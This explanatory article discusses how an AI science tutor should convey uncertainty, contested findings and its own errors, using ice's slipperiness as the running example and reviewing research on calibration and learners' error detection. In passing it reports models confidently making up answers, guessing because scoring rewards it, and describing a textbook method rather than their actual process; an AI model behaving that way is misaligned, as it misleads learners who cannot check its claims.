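# How an AI that teaches science should convey uncertainty, contested findings and its own errors

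## What a science tutor can be unsure about

An AI tutor is a program that uses a large language model to explain a subject, ask students questions and comment on their answers. The model has learned from a vast body of text how to continue any passage of writing. In science, some of the tutor's explanations will be wrong, and some of the questions students ask have no agreed answer yet. Students usually cannot tell which explanations are wrong or which questions are unsettled, so the tutor's designers have to decide how much doubt it should express, and about what.

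When a tutor says "I'm not sure", it can mean at least three things. Researchers in the field may disagree. The science may be settled, but the tutor may have it wrong. Or the tutor may have the science right but have misread the student, and so correct a mistake the student didn't make or miss one they did.

### One question about ice

Suppose a student asks why ice is slippery. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Is Ice Slippery?* (2025), physicists generally agree that a thin watery layer on the surface is responsible. They disagree about why the layer forms. In the mid-1800s the engineer James Thomson proposed that the pressure of a foot melts the ice. Frank Bowden and T. P. Hughes, at Cambridge in the 1930s, attributed the melting to heat from friction. Michael Faraday's observations in 1842 had suggested that the surface is wet before anything touches it. In 2025 a group at Saarland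 University argued that sliding breaks up the crystal mechanically, without melting it.

Experiments disagree about whether frictional heating makes ice slippery. Daniel Bonn's group at the University of Amsterdam moved a piece of metal over ice at various speeds and found the ice equally slippery at all of them. That is evidence against this explanation, since faster sliding should make more heat. Bore, Persson and Sveinsson (2026), in *Why ice is so slippery*, simulated glass sliding on ice and concluded that a very thin film exists at rest and that frictional heating then makes the ice far more slippery. Their model fits experiments with glass and granite in which friction falls as speed rises. They also say that the field has reached no consensus.

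A tutor can report all of this with high confidence, including that physicists still disagree about why the layer forms. Saying "I'm not sure" would mislead the student, who would reasonably assume that a better tutor, or the textbook, has the answer.

Suppose the tutor replies that a skater's weight melts the ice. Pressure does lower the melting point of ice, as Lord Kelvin confirmed by experiment, but the effect is far too small. Bowden and Hughes calculated that a skier would have to weigh thousands of kilograms to melt the surface this way, and Bonn told Scientific American for *We all know ice is slippery* that a decent amount of melting would take ten elephants on a single skate. In some simulations pressure still helps thicken the film on the ice, so the settled claim is only that a skater's weight alone is not enough to make ice slippery. A tutor that teaches otherwise has made an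 ordinary error, which it can correct by checking.

The student may also offer an answer, such as "It melts when you step on it." That could mean that the ice melts because of the person's weight, the warmth of the shoe, or rubbing. If the tutor guesses wrong, it will give a correct explanation that isn't the one the student needed.

This problem is hardest to spot when the student's answer is right. Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, studied real responses from a mathematics platform in which students had reached the correct answer by faulty reasoning. In one example, a student works out (−8) − (−5) by taking 5 from 8 and adding a minus sign "since there are negatives". The answer, −3, is right, but the same rule fails on (−5) − (−8). Google's Gemini 3 Flash caught 84% of such cases. But because they make up under 2% of all responses, the model would raise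 about four false alarms for every case it correctly flagged.

Noticing a mistake is also a different skill from working out what caused it. In *MisconceptDialogue*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2026) asked five small open models to pick the misconception behind an error from a list of 55. The best model was right 54.5% of the time, and the model best at spotting errors in mixed work was the worst at naming their cause. Larger models may well do better. Human teachers also vary in how well they understand students' errors. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), which introduces a dataset of student work, cites research in which students learned more from teachers who could predict the most common wrong answer.

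The right response depends on what the tutor is unsure about. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that an ambiguous request calls for a clarifying question, while a doubtful fact calls for looking it up or deferring to someone else. A tutor unsure what the student meant should ask a question such as "what do you think makes it melt?" before explaining, and a tutor unsure of a fact should consult a source. If the science itself is unsettled, a search can confirm that but can't resolve the dispute, so the tutor has to describe the disagreement.

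### How a language model produces an answer

During training, the developer's software adjusts billions of numbers inside a language model so that it better predicts the next word in real text. Further training turns the model into an assistant that answers questions. To reply to a student, the model scores possible next words based on everything written so far, adds one, and repeats. This process doesn't check whether the finished sentence is true unless the designers add a search or a separate check.

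*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a mechanism inside one of the company's older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, that leads it to decline questions by default. A competing signal for familiar names switches that default off. Sometimes the signal fires for a name the model recognizes but has no facts about, and the model then makes up a plausible answer.

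The researchers also studied how the model added 36 and 59. One internal path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, as in a school textbook. So a student who asks a tutor "how did you get that?" may get a good explanation of the method people use rather than an account of what the model did.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes plausible inventions to both training and scoring. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can only learn them by seeing them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the paper's analysis predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. Scoring then rewards guessing, as it does for students in an exam. Most tests award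 one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so developers who tune their models to such tests end up with models that guess.

An AI model's guesses come out in the same assured prose as everything else it writes. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites a Columbia Journalism Review test in which ChatGPT had to identify news articles from snippets. It was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its answers and never declined to answer. Asking a model to give its confidence as a number does not necessarily help. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had six models guess authors' ages and state their confidence. Three were slightly more confident when they were wrong, Claude Fable 5 was slightly more confident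 when it was right, and the other two showed no detectable relation between confidence and correctness. This was one odd, narrow task, and the models would probably do better on school physics questions.

A model's knowledge also depends on when it was trained. Developers rarely make major updates because retraining is impractical to do often and can damage what a model learned earlier, as *LLMLagBench* (2025) explains. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists a release date of September 1, 2026 and a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of June 2026, the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. A tutor built on this model could use the version of the ice paper by Bore and colleagues dated October 8 only by searching, because that version is later than the cutoff.

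A model can give outdated answers even about changes that happened before its training cutoff. Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, tested 67 models on a July 2025 reform that cut the number of Vietnam's provinces from 63 to 34. At least 20 of the models had learned about the reform, but when asked a plain question about an old address, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of cases. Adding a date to the question raised that to as much as 100%. A science tutor could likewise answer a plain question with an older finding even though it has learned the revised one.

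### Calibration, accuracy and faithful expression

If students can't judge a claim by the tutor's tone, the tutor needs another way to tell them how far to rely on it. The usual standard is calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy. Ulmer and colleagues explain that a system that reports a confidence of 0.45 should be right 45 times in 100.

Imagine three tutors, each of which makes 100 claims.

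| Tutor | Stated confidence | Claims | True claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 40 | 38 |
| A | 80% | 30 | 24 |
| A | 60% | 30 | 18 |
| B | 80% | 100 | 80 |
| C | 99% | 100 | 90 |

Accuracy is the share of claims that are true, which is 80% for A and B and 90% for C. Calibration is how closely each row's confidence matches its results. A and B are perfectly calibrated. C is the most accurate but is miscalibrated, because its confidence implies 99 true claims and only 90 are true.

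Researchers often reduce this to one number, the expected calibration error. They group claims by stated confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A and B score 0, and C scores 0.09.

The table also shows why calibration alone is not enough. B attaches "80%" to every claim, which is accurate on average but doesn't help students find the 20 false ones. A's students know to be careful with the 60% group. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) therefore separately measures discriminability, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. C's students hear half as many false claims as A's but get no warning about any of them, so which tutor is better depends on what students do with the warnings.

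Faithful expression is how closely the tutor's wording matches the model's internal confidence, whether or not the claim is true. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) scores it as 1 − |D − C|, where D is how decisive the wording sounds and C is the internal confidence, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

One way to estimate C is to have the model answer the same question repeatedly and check how often its answers agree. Suppose a tutor says friction makes ice slippery in six answers out of ten and contradicts that in the other four, so C is about 0.6. If it tells the student "Friction melts the ice", with no hedge, D is close to 1 and the score is about 0.6. If it says "Friction probably melts the ice", which a reader might take as 0.7, the score is about 0.9.

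A model that has learned a textbook error may repeat it ten times out of ten. If it then states the error without hedging, it gets a perfect score for faithfulness, because its wording matches its confidence. Only calibration links that confidence to how often the model is right.

Current models struggle even to use their own hedges consistently. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) estimated the internal confidence that went with each hedging phrase in 13 models. For GPT-5, the phrase predicted the model's confidence to within about 0.11 on the same kind of task, but only to within 0.26 on a different kind. A student who had learned how confident the tutor was when it said "probably" in one subject would have little reason to assume the word meant the same in the next. Internal confidence is itself an estimate, and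 Gani and colleagues got different results for the same pieces of reasoning when they measured it in three ways.

The reader's side is no tidier. Ulmer and colleagues report that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%.

### Why a learner differs from an expert

Ulmer and colleagues note that listeners ordinarily protect themselves from false claims by judging how reliable the source is and how plausible the content is. A physicist who reads that a skater's weight melts the ice can repeat Bowden and Hughes's calculation and reject the claim. Beginners have little knowledge with which to judge the content, so they have to rely on the source, and with a language model that often means relying on its tone.

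The damage also lasts longer. Lee and colleagues, summarizing decades of education research, describe misconceptions as coherent patterns of wrong reasoning that resist correction when a teacher simply presents the right answer. An expert knows hundreds of facts that contradict a false belief, but for a beginner that belief may be one of the few things available for interpreting the next lesson. A student who believes that skates glide because their pressure melts the ice will expect heavy people to glide better than light ones. The same student may later learn that a glacier's weight can melt ice at its points of contact, and take this as proof of the explanation for skates.

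### Simplification and falsehood

A tutor still doesn't have to tell beginners everything. Teachers simplify constantly, and the standard example is Newtonian mechanics, the account of force and motion that schools teach first. Strictly speaking, Einstein's theory of relativity has replaced it. In Newtonian mechanics, a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, *mv*, whereas relativity divides *mv* by √(1 − *v*²/*c*²), where *c* is the speed of light.

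For a skater at 10 metres per second, Newton's and Einstein's formulas for momentum differ by less than one part in a thousand trillion. At half the speed of light, Newton's figure is about 13% too low. Newton's laws fail completely for a proton in the Large Hadron Collider, where using them to calculate its speed from its energy gives more than a hundred times the speed of light.

Newton's laws are true enough for a school course. They give correct predictions for every case the student will meet there, physicists know where they break down and by how much, and relativity reduces to them at low speeds, so the student will not have to unlearn them. A tutor can be entirely honest by adding that the laws work for anything much slower than light. Saying that they "may be wrong" raises a doubt the student cannot use.

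By comparison, the belief that a moving object needs a constant force to keep it moving is just as simple and agrees with everyday experience of pushing furniture, but it is false at every level. A puck on smooth ice keeps sliding long after it leaves the stick, and a student has to give up this belief before Newton's first law makes sense.

By the same test, a tutor can fairly simplify for a young child by saying "ice is slippery because a thin watery film covers it", but "your weight melts it" is false. Frictional melting is harder to classify. Quanta Magazine reports that it still appears in textbooks and that many scientists reject it, while simulations by Bore and colleagues support frictional heating without melting. A tutor cannot defend "friction melts the ice" as a simplification until physicists establish that it is at least roughly true.

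## Four views of how much doubt a learner should see

A tutor's designers have to decide how much to tell students about which claims are disputed, doubtful or fair simplifications, even when they know the answers themselves. Developers and researchers lean toward four approaches. The tutor could state how sure it is of each claim (stated confidence). It could use doubt as teaching material, so that students get into the habit of checking (doubt as lesson). It could give beginners one clear account and leave doubt for later (settled science first). Or its designers could concentrate on removing errors, so that students need fewer warnings (error prevention). Few of the people who make these arguments would say they belong to a camp, and several hold parts of more than one view.

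Suppose a student asks an AI tutor why ice is slippery. The tutor is almost certain that a thin watery film covers the ice, and about 60% confident that heat from friction is a large part of what makes it slippery.

### Stated confidence

AI developers have put this view into the rules they publish for their own models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic wants Claude to acknowledge uncertainty when it is relevant and to express each belief with as much confidence as it has, even if that means disagreeing with official scientific bodies. It also wants Claude to avoid creating false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements.

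Giving a vague answer to avoid controversy counts as "epistemic cowardice", so a tutor can break these rules by hedging too much as well as too little. If a student asks whether a skater's weight alone makes ice slippery, answering "scientists have different views" would be dishonest, because physicists have settled the question.

OpenAI (2025) gives more practical guidance in its Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, a model should express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, change what the user does. It should take more care when it is less sure or when a wrong answer could do more damage. It should use phrases like "I think" or "it might be" and give percentages only to people who ask for them. One example is a science question about how many species of megafauna (very large animals) died out in the last ice age.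 OpenAI accepts "over 100" and "100-150" as answers but rejects "127", which is more exact than the model can support.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026 and clarified how models should handle false premises. A student who asks "why does my weight melt the ice?" is starting from a false premise.

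*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) argues that a model that keeps quiet whenever it might be wrong would withhold too many right answers. Even a well-calibrated model can be poor at telling which of its answers are wrong. In the paper's simulation, such a model gets 25% of its answers wrong, and getting that down to 5% by withholding doubtful answers means withholding 52% of the right ones too.

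The loss depends on how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The simulated model scores 0.71. At 0.85, the top of the usual range in the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, the model would still have to withhold about 28% of its right answers. The loss becomes negligible only at about 0.95.

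Hedging lets the tutor still give answers it doubts, marked as doubtful. Hedges are useful only if they vary with the model's confidence. Yona and colleagues compare this to a doctor who doesn't know everything, but whom patients trust because the doctor distinguishes a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis. They respond to the complaint that users dislike hedging by saying that a model can flag only the one date or line of code it doubts.

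The argument covers short factual questions, many of them obscure, answered by models without search. A tutor answering standard school questions would probably make far fewer errors to begin with, so silence would do less harm.

On this view, the tutor might tell the student: "A thin watery film makes ice slippery. Physicists agree on that, but not on why it forms. I think heat from friction matters a lot, though some experiments suggest it doesn't." The student can then distinguish what physicists agree on from the tutor's own opinion.

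*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models, all now old, and found that they largely failed to match their wording to their internal confidence. Prompting the models to reflect on their confidence improved the match by up to 61%. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) instead trained models on their own answers with suitable hedges added. Neither method helps when a model is confident and wrong. Yona and colleagues call these errors "honest mistakes" and accept that only more knowledge will fix them.

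### Doubt as lesson

A student with a perfectly calibrated tutor could still learn to believe whatever the tutor sounds sure about. People who favor using doubt as a lesson want students to learn to check claims for themselves, since that is a large part of what scientists do. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for the risks of AI tutoring, treats a reply as risky if it frames conclusions as fully settled or presents the tutor as unquestionably correct.

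Researchers on Saarland University's *Fallible AI tutoring* project are testing whether a tutor's unreliability could be useful. They are designing a learning platform that varies how accurate the tutor is and how confident it sounds. A student who feels unsure about the tutor may examine its answers more closely and pay more attention to how well they understand the lesson. The project has not yet reported results.

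The tutor can also encourage students to doubt their own reasoning. Li, Chen and colleagues tried this in *Comparing Epistemic Emotions and User Experience Across Two AI Instructional Designs* with a biology tutor called the AI-Navigator. It looks for signs that a student is unsure about a concept, a procedure or the evidence for a conclusion. It may then raise the uncertainty by asking the student to reconsider an assumption, sustain it by withholding confirmation, or reduce it if the student needs help.

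Li and colleagues compared the AI-Navigator with a more conventional AI-Tutor that gave short, clear explanations and follow-up questions. Neither tool gave away answers. Thirty-four undergraduates took a lab quiz, with one class section using each tool. The students rated the AI-Navigator 3.29 out of 5 for helpfulness, against 4.12 for the AI-Tutor, and enjoyed it less. They also reported slightly more confusion with it, but with so few students the difference could easily be due to chance. Other differences between the two classes may also have affected the ratings. The researchers have not yet measured whether the extra uncertainty helped anyone learn biology.

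There is more evidence about incorrect worked examples, which show a problem with a full solution that contains at least one wrong step. *The Role of Worked Examples in Supporting Early Math Learning* gives the example of a long subtraction in which the solver forgot to carry a one. The student has to follow every step to find the mistake.

Wesenberg, Krieglstein and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of the order and congruency*, explain why this might work. Students can easily accept a correct step without much thought, but a wrong step can leave them stuck until they work out where a rule applies and where it doesn't. In six of seven studies, a mixture of correct and incorrect examples worked better than correct examples alone, and the benefit was clearest when teachers explicitly asked students to compare the two kinds. In a related method called productive failure, students attempt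 problems they probably can't solve before anyone explains how. The failed attempt shows them what they don't know, so they pay attention to it when the explanation comes.

But an incorrect worked example is very different from a tutor's mistake. *Learning from errors*, a study of medical students in China, describes such an example as combining a common, well-documented misconception, prompts that help students explain what went wrong, and the correct solution. After a tutor's accidental mistake, the student has the misconception without the prompts or the solution, and usually doesn't know that anything is wrong. The research therefore supports planned errors that students know they are looking for, but it doesn't justify being relaxed about unplanned ones.

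A tutor built on this view might answer the ice question like this: "Many people think your weight melts the ice. Pressure does lower the melting point, but a skier would have to weigh thousands of kilograms to melt the surface that way. So what else could make it wet?" After the student has tried to answer, the tutor would describe the film and the rival explanations for it, and suggest another source to check them against.

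### Settled science first

That reply is hard for a beginner to take in. According to cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller and others developed, people can hold only a few pieces of new information in mind at once. As Wesenberg and colleagues describe the theory, learning means building structures in long-term memory that join many pieces into one. For a physicist, "pressure lowers the melting point of ice" is a single familiar idea, but a beginner has to think about pressure, melting points and how one affects the other before asking whether the effect is big enough to matter.

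The theory distinguishes two kinds of load. Intrinsic load comes from the subject itself. It depends on how many ideas the student must consider together, and it falls as the student learns more. Extraneous load comes from the presentation, such as awkward wording or irrelevant additions, and teachers should cut it where they can.

Both kinds of load matter for a tutor deciding whether to express doubt. A real dispute about why ice is slippery adds intrinsic load, because the student must keep in mind several explanations and the evidence for each. Attaching "I could be wrong about this" to a settled fact adds extraneous load, because it gives the student something to worry about other than physics.

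The main evidence for giving beginners clear guidance comes from studies of correct worked examples. Wesenberg and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) in which students who got worked examples scored an average of 0.57 standard deviations higher than students who only solved problems. A standard deviation is the typical spread of students' scores, and a gap of 0.57 would move an average student ahead of about 72% of the comparison group.

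*A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (2023) also found a medium-sized benefit, and correct examples did particularly well. The education blog Learning and the Brain concludes that students learn more from correct examples alone than from a mix of correct and incorrect ones, but notes that most of the 43 studies covered algebra and geometry in middle and high schools.

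This seems to contradict the six studies that favored a mixture. Students' prior knowledge may explain part of the difference. In some of the experiments that Wesenberg and colleagues reviewed, students who knew little learned more from correct examples, while students who knew more did better when some examples were wrong. Researchers call this kind of switch the expertise reversal effect, though other experiments found no such pattern. The effect also appears outside mathematics. *Greater Cognitive Effort for Better Learning* describes experiments in which readers with little background understood a text better when it explained more, while well-informed readers understood it better when it explained less.

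Wesenberg and colleagues also ran an experiment with 83 university students learning methods of mental arithmetic. Some students saw a correct example first, and others saw an incorrect one first. The order made no difference to how much they learned overall. Students who saw the correct example first reported less mental load, while those who saw the incorrect one first judged their own performance more accurately.

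Tiffany Li, who studies education technology, would be cautious about letting beginners use chatbots at all. Her team planted errors in a chatbot's answers, and learners in the experiment reported few of them. Li suggested in Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) that chatbots may not suit students meeting a concept for the first time. Some participants checked an answer only when it contradicted what they already believed, which doesn't work for someone who knows little or has misconceptions. Students who have learned the basics could use a chatbot, for example to prepare for a test.

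This argument supports protecting beginners from errors, but only indirectly supports protecting them from doubt. The worked-example studies compared kinds of problems and solutions, so they can't show how much a single "probably" hinders a beginner either, and the effect may be very small.

A tutor following this view would say "Ice is slippery because a thin watery film covers it," let the student use the idea, and leave the physicists' dispute for a later lesson. This works well until the student asks why the film is there. Physicists haven't settled that question, so the tutor has to admit that or change the subject.

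### Error prevention

A clear explanation only helps if it is right. In No More Marking's *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work*, Daisy Christodoulou points out that schools already have teaching materials with almost no errors, such as textbooks and intelligent tutoring systems, software from before language models that sets problems and responds to students' answers. By the second edition of either, people have usually found and fixed most of the mistakes. An AI tutor has to be better than both these materials and a human tutor.

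Christodoulou was impressed by a recent trial in UK schools in which a Google model made errors in only 0.14% of its messages. But at that rate, a student who exchanged 50 messages a lesson, five lessons a week, for 35 weeks would get about 12 wrong messages out of 8,750. Christodoulou thinks that is enough for students to start doubting the chatbot even when it is right. Human supervisors removed the errors before students saw them, so the trial doesn't show how a year of uncorrected errors would affect students.

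Warnings also work badly when errors are this rare. A general disclaimer doesn't help a student find 12 bad messages among 8,750. Suppose the tutor flagged doubtful messages, catching all 12 bad ones but also 5% of the good ones. The student would see about 437 false alarms in the year, or 36 for every real error, and would probably start ignoring the flags.

So on this view designers should focus on accuracy. They can restrict the tutor to explanations that experts have approved, have it check its answers before sending them, or have a person review them. No More Marking, a writing-assessment company, has had to take a similar approach because it can't get models to write specific questions about each student's mistakes reliably enough. Instead, the AI gives more general comments on content, where it is less likely to go wrong, and students practice technical points with multiple-choice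 questions prepared in advance.

Christodoulou acknowledges that material prepared in advance often fails to address what the student is confused about. The comparison with textbooks is also an estimate, since Christodoulou gives no measured error rate for them, and the trial was in mathematics. Even carefully edited science textbooks can mislead. Some say that ice is slippery because friction melts it, although physicists disagree about this explanation. Editors who are good at catching misprints may not notice that a scientific question is open.

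For the ice question, the tutor would look up an explanation that a physicist had approved, such as "A thin watery film covers the ice and makes it slippery. Scientists are still working out why it forms." It wouldn't mention its 60% hunch about friction. If the student asked about something the approved material didn't cover, the tutor would pass the question to a teacher.

### Where the views are compatible

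One course could use all four approaches. Students could start with a vetted explanation of the film, move on to the mistake about the skater's weight once they understand melting, and hear how confident the tutor is when they ask about something outside the vetted material. *Wrong answers, right learning*, a guide for teachers from the University of Maine at Presque Isle, recommends part of this sequence, advising teachers to avoid overwhelming novices and to consider more error analysis as students gain expertise. It draws on a 2025 review of 40 studies by Dieterich, Rumann and Rodemer, which found that the benefit of incorrect examples depends strongly on the prompts and feedback that go with them, how hard the task is and what students already know.

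The developers' rules also allow this. Anthropic does not consider it deceptive for Claude to answer accurately within a framework that is clear from context, so Claude can explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works. A tutor could teach Newtonian mechanics on the same basis, but the framework may be less clear to a beginner than the tutor's designers assume, because the beginner may not know that there is any other kind of mechanics. Anthropic also wants Claude to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude, which is close to the Saarland researchers' aim.

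OpenAI's rules include several ways to prevent errors. When a model's confidence in an answer is too low, it can look the matter up, hedge or say that it can't answer confidently, and it should leave out inessential details in which its confidence is low. Yona and colleagues say that expressing uncertainty should accompany efforts to make models more knowledgeable, not replace them.

Christodoulou, who cares most about keeping errors out, also expects some to get through and wants new norms for dealing with them. When a teacher makes a mistake in class, two or three puzzled students raise their hands, but a student alone with a chatbot has no classmates to help catch it. OpenAI asks its models to acknowledge a significant error immediately and correct it. None of the four camps seems likely to object to this, though it only helps if somebody notices the error.

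### Where they part

The views conflict when a tutor is unsure of a claim and has to decide what to tell the student. OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes, from best to worst, as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. That ranking doesn't settle when to hedge, because it leaves open how much worse each outcome is than the one before.

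Suppose a confident claim scores +2 if right and −6 if wrong, a hedged claim scores +1 if right and −1 if wrong, and saying nothing scores 0. If the tutor is 70% sure of a claim, stating it confidently scores an average of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 6 = −0.4. Hedging scores an average of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = +0.4, so the tutor should hedge. With these scores, it should speak confidently above about 83%, hedge between 50% and 83%, and say nothing below 50%.

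Each of the other views changes one score. If students learn from finding a flagged error, a hedged wrong answer might score +0.5. If hedges confuse beginners, a hedged right answer might score only +0.2. If students remember the claim and forget the hedge, a hedged wrong answer is nearly as bad as a confident one and might score −5.

| View | Score that changes | Hedging when 70% sure | Hedging when 40% sure |
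|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | none | +0.40 | −0.20 |
| Doubt as lesson | hedged wrong answer: +0.5 | +0.85 | +0.70 |
| Settled science first | hedged right answer: +0.2 | −0.16 | −0.52 |
| Error prevention | hedged wrong answer: −5 | −0.80 | −2.60 |

Saying nothing scores 0, so a hedged claim is worth making only when its expected score is positive. People who agree on OpenAI's ranking can therefore want opposite things from a tutor. Someone who treats doubt as a lesson would want the tutor to offer even a claim that is probably false, as long as it flags the doubt, while someone focused on preventing errors would want it to leave out a claim that is probably true until it has checked the claim.

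Researchers can't measure these scores directly, but they can study the facts behind them:

- How often do students notice that a tutor is wrong when nobody tells them where to look?
- When a tutor says "I think", do students check the claim, ignore the hedge, or start to distrust everything else it says?
- If beginners hear that scientists disagree about one finding, do they understand it better, or do they begin to doubt settled findings too?
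- Do students learn more from a tutor that makes them struggle than from one that explains things clearly, and can they tell which of the two taught them more?
- Can a model's confidence pick out its wrong answers well enough for the hedges to land on them, and does the tutor stand by a correct answer when a student objects?
- How many errors are left after checking and review, and do students with such a tutor learn more than students with a good textbook or a human teacher?

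## Whether learners notice a tutor's mistakes

Students mostly don't notice a tutor's mistakes when nobody tells them which answers to doubt. The most direct evidence comes from *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025), which tested an introductory statistics chatbot in a Coursera-style online course. Li's team programmed the chatbot to make specific factual errors about the course topics. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and asked the chatbot for help when they wanted it. They could also use an online textbook and search engines. Every reply had a button for reporting problems, and participants earned a small cash bonus for reporting them.

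Participants had more help and encouragement to catch errors than most students get, but they still had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting one, according to Stevens Institute of Technology. Some may have noticed an error without reporting it, but their practice results suggest that most did not notice. Participants who met errors got 25% to 30% of the problems right, compared with 60% to 66% on the same problems for a group whose chatbot made no errors.

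Those figures come from practice with the chatbot at hand, so they don't show how long the damage lasts. The study was also quasi-experimental, so the researchers did not fully control who met an error and under what conditions. They used a statistical model to estimate the errors' effects and concluded that undetected errors harmed both learning and self-efficacy, a person's belief in their own ability. A student who trusts a wrong rule and then keeps failing problems may decide they are bad at statistics.

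Non-native English speakers and participants with less chatbot experience were less likely to report an error. Women and people who knew little about statistics had larger drops in accuracy when they encountered one.

### Why people don't check

Some of Li's participants checked only answers that contradicted their beliefs. Others, especially those new to the topic, assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did. Li thinks its eloquent, confident style encouraged this, and participants who trusted it less were better at reporting its errors. In a later paper, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) also blame mental overload and a preference for short-term gains. For example, a student with ten problems due tomorrow has good reason to accept an answer and move on.

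Making answers easy to check doesn't solve this. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

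Many participants still accepted wrong answers. Whether they checked depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as trust in chatbots, and little on the answer itself. Some checked everything and others nothing. People who consulted a second AI system tended to be more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search did not. Participants also agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was friendly, which is a concern for designers who want a tutor to be encouraging. However, these were trivia questions that paid £0.10 each, and students may take more care over a subject they have to pass.

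People are much better at noticing mistakes when asked to judge each answer. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, showed 38 engineering students four solutions by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, two right and two wrong, to problems in mechanics and electromagnetism. The students, who had all taken or were taking a relevant course, rejected the wrong solutions 92% of the time.

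They also rejected 21% of the correct solutions. Suppose they judged 1,000 answers from a tutor that is wrong 5% of the time. At those rates, they would reject 46 of the 50 wrong answers and about 200 of the 950 correct ones, so about four in five rejected answers would be correct.

Students who used AI more often were worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Regular use may make people less critical, or students who find the subject hard may use AI more. The study included only 38 students from one university, so it can't show which explanation is right.

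### When wrong feedback does less harm

Two sets of experiments in mathematics seem to contradict Li's result. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups. All four groups worked on twelve problems in an online tutoring system. One group received accurate feedback written by a language model. Half of the second group's feedback contained errors, as did all of the third group's. The fourth group received no feedback.

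Learners whose feedback was accurate and learners whose feedback was always wrong both improved more than learners who got no feedback. The researchers suggest that learners given only wrong feedback noticed the errors and thought harder as a result. These learners did report more confusion and spend longer on the problems than the group without feedback, and learners who received more errors rated the feedback as less accurate.

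This gives some support for using doubt as a lesson. But Steinbach and colleagues report no significant improvement in the group whose feedback was wrong half the time, and that group was closer to a student with a real tutor. People can learn to ignore feedback that is always wrong, but if it is only sometimes wrong, they have to work out when. The difference between the groups could also be chance, since each had only about 63 people.

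We can't tell from the experiment whether learners liked the faulty feedback, because Steinbach and colleagues contradict themselves in their abstract. They first report that the group whose feedback was always wrong found its feedback more useful than the other two feedback groups found theirs, and then that learners found feedback less useful as errors increased.

*Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which people practiced high-school-level problems with various kinds of help, then answered similar new questions without help. In the first experiment, with 1,200 participants, people learned more from a language model's explanations than from correct answers alone. In the second, people who read explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers learned less than those who read correct explanations, but more than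 those who saw only the correct answer.

### What could explain the difference

Kumar's experiment planted arithmetic errors in explanations, while Li's planted factual errors about statistics in a chatbot's answers. Suppose a tutor explains that 15% of 80 is 0.15 × 80, then gives the result as 14 instead of 12. A student can catch the mistake with a calculator, and even one who misses it has learned a method that will work on the next problem. But if a tutor tells a beginner that the median is the sum of the values divided by how many there are, the student has learned the definition of the mean, and can get most questions about medians wrong even with perfect arithmetic.

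Learners can spot some errors more easily than others. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports the UK trial that Christodoulou discusses, in which human tutors found five faulty messages among the 3,617 that the AI had drafted. One included the Chinese word for "triangle" in an English sentence. Another gave 2 as the highest common factor of 6 and 9, which the supervising tutor changed to 3. A student would notice the Chinese word, but one who was unsure about factors might accept the 2.

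Even a simple wrong number is hard to spot when people have nothing to compare it with. Jake Hofman, who worked with Kumar and colleagues, described a separate experiment in which people used a search tool built on a language model to choose between cars. When the tool gave a wrong figure, Hofman said, people "basically didn't notice" and often made the wrong choice as a result.

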